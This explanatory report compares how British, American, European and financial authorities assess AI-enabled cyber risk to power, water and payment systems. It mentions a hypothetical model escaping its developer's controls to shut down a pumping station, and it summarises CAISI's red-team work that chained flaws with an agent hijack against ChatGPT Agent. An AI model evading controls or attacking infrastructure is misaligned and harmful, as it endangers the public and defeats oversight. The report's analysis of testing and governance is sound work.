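The NCSC says that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date, and that downloadable models will probably have similar abilities during 2027. It wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours. Many utilities need months, so for them it is more realistic to disconnect whatever doesn't need to be online. That would also have protected the water controllers that attackers disabled in July.

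### The national risk register

British ministers use a classified assessment to compare cyberattacks with each other and with risks such as floods and pandemics. The Cabinet Office publishes a shorter version as the *National Risk Register* (2025). Officials write a reasonable worst case for each risk and rate its impact and likelihood on separate five-point scales. The likelihood bands run from below 0.2 per cent to above 25 per cent. Officials estimate the likelihood of deliberate attacks over two years, and of accidents and natural disasters over five.

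The register puts a failure of the whole national electricity transmission system in its highest impact category, "catastrophic". Everyone without a backup generator would lose power at once and without warning. The register rates cyberattacks on infrastructure, including power, as less severe. Officials evidently don't treat a national blackout as the reasonable worst case for a cyberattack, which is consistent with the public record of attacks on grids.

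The register's likelihood bands are so wide that an AI model could raise the chance of an attack from 6 to 24 per cent without moving it to another band. The register also rates attacks regardless of who or what carries them out, so a reader can't tell how much of a rating is due to AI. It is mainly useful to a developer as a check on scale. A company that claims its model could cause a national blackout is describing something worse than the government's scenario for a cyberattack, and should explain what has changed.

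### What US agencies know and test

The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a rare joint warning on 22 June 2026. Their intelligence alliance, the Five Eyes, expected advanced AI to increase cyber risk over the coming months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026). In NCSC's *The AI shift in cyber risk*, the agencies described the timescale as "not years, it is months".

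In August, five American agencies, including the NSA, CISA and the Department of Energy, warned about attackers who study industrial controllers with AI-written scripts. This is the most specific American statement about infrastructure. It is strong evidence that attackers want to reach the equipment and have found AI useful. It can't show what a more capable model would add, because it describes attackers using the tools they had at the time.

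US agencies can also study the targets. In 2024, the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general reported that a scan of 1,062 drinking water systems had found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 of them, which serve about 27 million people. A survey like this is more useful to an assessor than another exploit test because it shows how many utilities an attacker could enter without a Critical model. It doesn't show how many utilities could keep the water running by hand after an intrusion.

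The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the grid, runs an exercise called GridEx every two years. Power companies and officials work through a simulated combination of cyber and physical attacks and practise restoring service, a stage that model tests leave out. But the organisers write the attack in advance and decide how far the attackers get, so a developer can't use GridEx to judge whether a model would get that far.

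The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, is responsible for testing the models. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 that give it access to important models before and after release. In 2025, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI said the flaws seemed useless at first because of its other protections. CAISI then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within a day.

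That case is a good argument for outside testing, since competent people at the company had the same product and missed the attack. But CAISI was looking for flaws in a product's defences. Judging whether a model could disrupt a power company would also require the Department of Energy's knowledge of grid equipment.

The newest American check relies on private auditors. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

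Auditors will start before anyone has settled what they should check against, and they will be hired by the companies they judge. Companies also hire their own financial auditors, but financial auditing has detailed standards and legal penalties. Even a strict audit of controls would mainly establish whether a developer follows its own rules. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group met and recorded its reasons without knowing whether the group had judged the risk to the power grid correctly.

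### The European definition and its duties

The European Union has gone furthest in legally requiring developers to address the danger. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must comply with the law another way. The Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026.

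The code lists cyber offence as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The definition covers large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, "including on critical systems". A model could make such attacks much easier for newcomers or much more damaging, for example by finding flaws, writing exploits or running many attacks at once. Unlike OpenAI's Critical threshold, the definition covers models that only assist human attackers, and attacks on targets that aren't hardened. A model that guided hundreds of beginners through attacks on weak water utilities could therefore meet the definition.

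Signatories must write a safety framework, estimate the risks, decide whether they are acceptable and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. They must also report serious incidents. The shortest deadline, two days, applies when a model is involved in a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. A strict reading might exclude most of the attacks on record, because operators usually restored service within hours. Regulators would learn more if the deadline also applied to serious disruptions that operators reverse.

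OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how a developer puts these duties into practice. It is both the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the European code and the company's framework under California's law. It repeats the code's definition of cyber offence almost word for word, then sorts models into three tiers. Tier 1 covers models that offer help comparable to public sources, or material technical help with known methods. Tier 2 closely follows the High threshold and adds that the model gives substantial uplift to small organisations. Tier 3 is equivalent to the Critical threshold.

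OpenAI uses the same top tier for two very different amounts of harm. The governance framework covers a single incident that kills more than 50 people or destroys $1 billion of property, which is far below severe harm in the Preparedness Framework. A much less capable model might cause harm on that smaller scale, so a developer would expect to need a lower threshold for it. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of cyber harm, but the framework contains no estimates that would justify using one tier for both amounts.

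The framework also handles misuse and unprompted attacks by a model unevenly. Misuse falls under cyber offence. An unprompted attack could also fall under "loss of control", which covers evading a developer's controls and acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them. Shutting down a pumping station isn't one of those acts, but it would count if the model had escaped its controls to do it. OpenAI calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory.

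OpenAI's framework makes weaker commitments on outside checks than the code does. The code's signatories must generally have qualified independent evaluators test a model, unless it is no more dangerous than one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. OpenAI writes only that it "may" seek outside input. Irregular and AISI both tested Astra, so OpenAI has done more in practice than it commits to, and its framework should require what it already does.

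OpenAI also promises to decide every six months whether the report on its most capable models needs an update, and sooner if something undermines its conclusions. It can skip the update if the model's abilities haven't changed materially or OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. Two months passed between the releases of Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median cost of beating Zero Energy fell by 61 per cent, so the promise to review the report sooner matters more than the six-monthly review.

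### How financial authorities approach it

Financial regulators start from the service they need to protect. British banks must state the longest interruption that customers and markets could tolerate for each important service, and since March 2025 they have had to be able to stay within that limit. Assessors can use these limits as a fixed threshold for dangerous disruption, which they often lack for power and water.

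The Bank of England also tests whether banks can withstand an attack. In its CBEST programme, specialists study how real attackers operate and then use the same methods against a bank's live systems, usually without telling the staff who defend them. The results are confidential, but the tests include defenders who respond, which is the main thing AISI's ranges lack.

Other authorities estimate the danger from past losses. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* (April 2024) estimated that the most extreme losses from cyber incidents had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at $200 billion, 80 times as much. The IMF's estimate is a good guide to theft and ransomware, but it predates models like Astra. Past losses are also a poor guide to the harm from corrupted records or forged signatures, which have no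 precedent at that scale.

The Financial Stability Board coordinates regulators for the G20 countries. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, has expressed concerns similar to those of the Five Eyes about advanced AI, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Bailey is also governor of the Bank of England, so an assessor shouldn't count warnings from the Board and the Bank as fully separate opinions.

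### Where the assessments agree and differ

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews published research. It cites a competition in which an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. The experts were unsure whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. The report came out in February, before Mythos Preview and Astra, so its account of what models can do is already old.

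Each method gives good evidence about a different part of the problem:

| Method | Example | Strongest on | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence forecast | NCSC | Attackers' aims and methods | Outsiders can't check the evidence |
| Risk scale | National Risk Register | Comparing national emergencies | Doesn't isolate the effect of AI |
| Incident warning | Five US agencies | What attackers already do | Attacks that nobody has tried |
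| Exercise | GridEx, CBEST | Response and recovery | A script or human experts take the attacker's part |
| Model test | AISI, CAISI | What a model can do | Few defenders and little physical equipment |
| Expert review | International AI Safety Report | Published research | Goes out of date quickly |

The bodies broadly agree that AI is making familiar attacks faster and cheaper, and that neglected systems are in the most danger. They disagree more about whether attackers or defenders will benefit. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, so attacks will probably grow while automated defences struggle to keep up. Martin notes that, by then, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

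Chismon's argument is more persuasive for utilities, which patch slowly, than for large software companies. The lack of a surge is only mildly reassuring, because new methods take time to spread and a careful intruder may stay hidden for months.

Assessments also differ somewhat on whether attackers will need new methods. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports the NCSC's judgement that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. On Zero Energy, however, the models needed to do original research. Both can be right, because attackers will use the easiest method that works. An old method is enough against a small water utility, while a hardened bank may require a new one.

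A guest commentary for RUSI suggests that if both sides have equally good AI, the advantage would move to areas where people still contribute, including operations that affect physical equipment. That fits the evidence from grids and water plants, where knowledge of the site has been harder to obtain than a way in. It also means that the part of an attack governments have tested least may decide whether it succeeds.

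None of these bodies has published a test in which a current model attacks a realistic power, water or payment system while the system's usual staff defend it. They also have not published a test of many simultaneous intrusions, or of how long customers would lose service after a model's attack. AISI's Cooling Tower includes industrial equipment but no reported defenders. GridEx and CBEST do include defenders, but they were not designed to measure a model's abilities.

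Governments are well placed to run such tests because AISI and CAISI have access to the models, and the Department of Energy and British operators know the equipment. Governments could keep the details secret and still publish how many attempts interrupted service and for how long.
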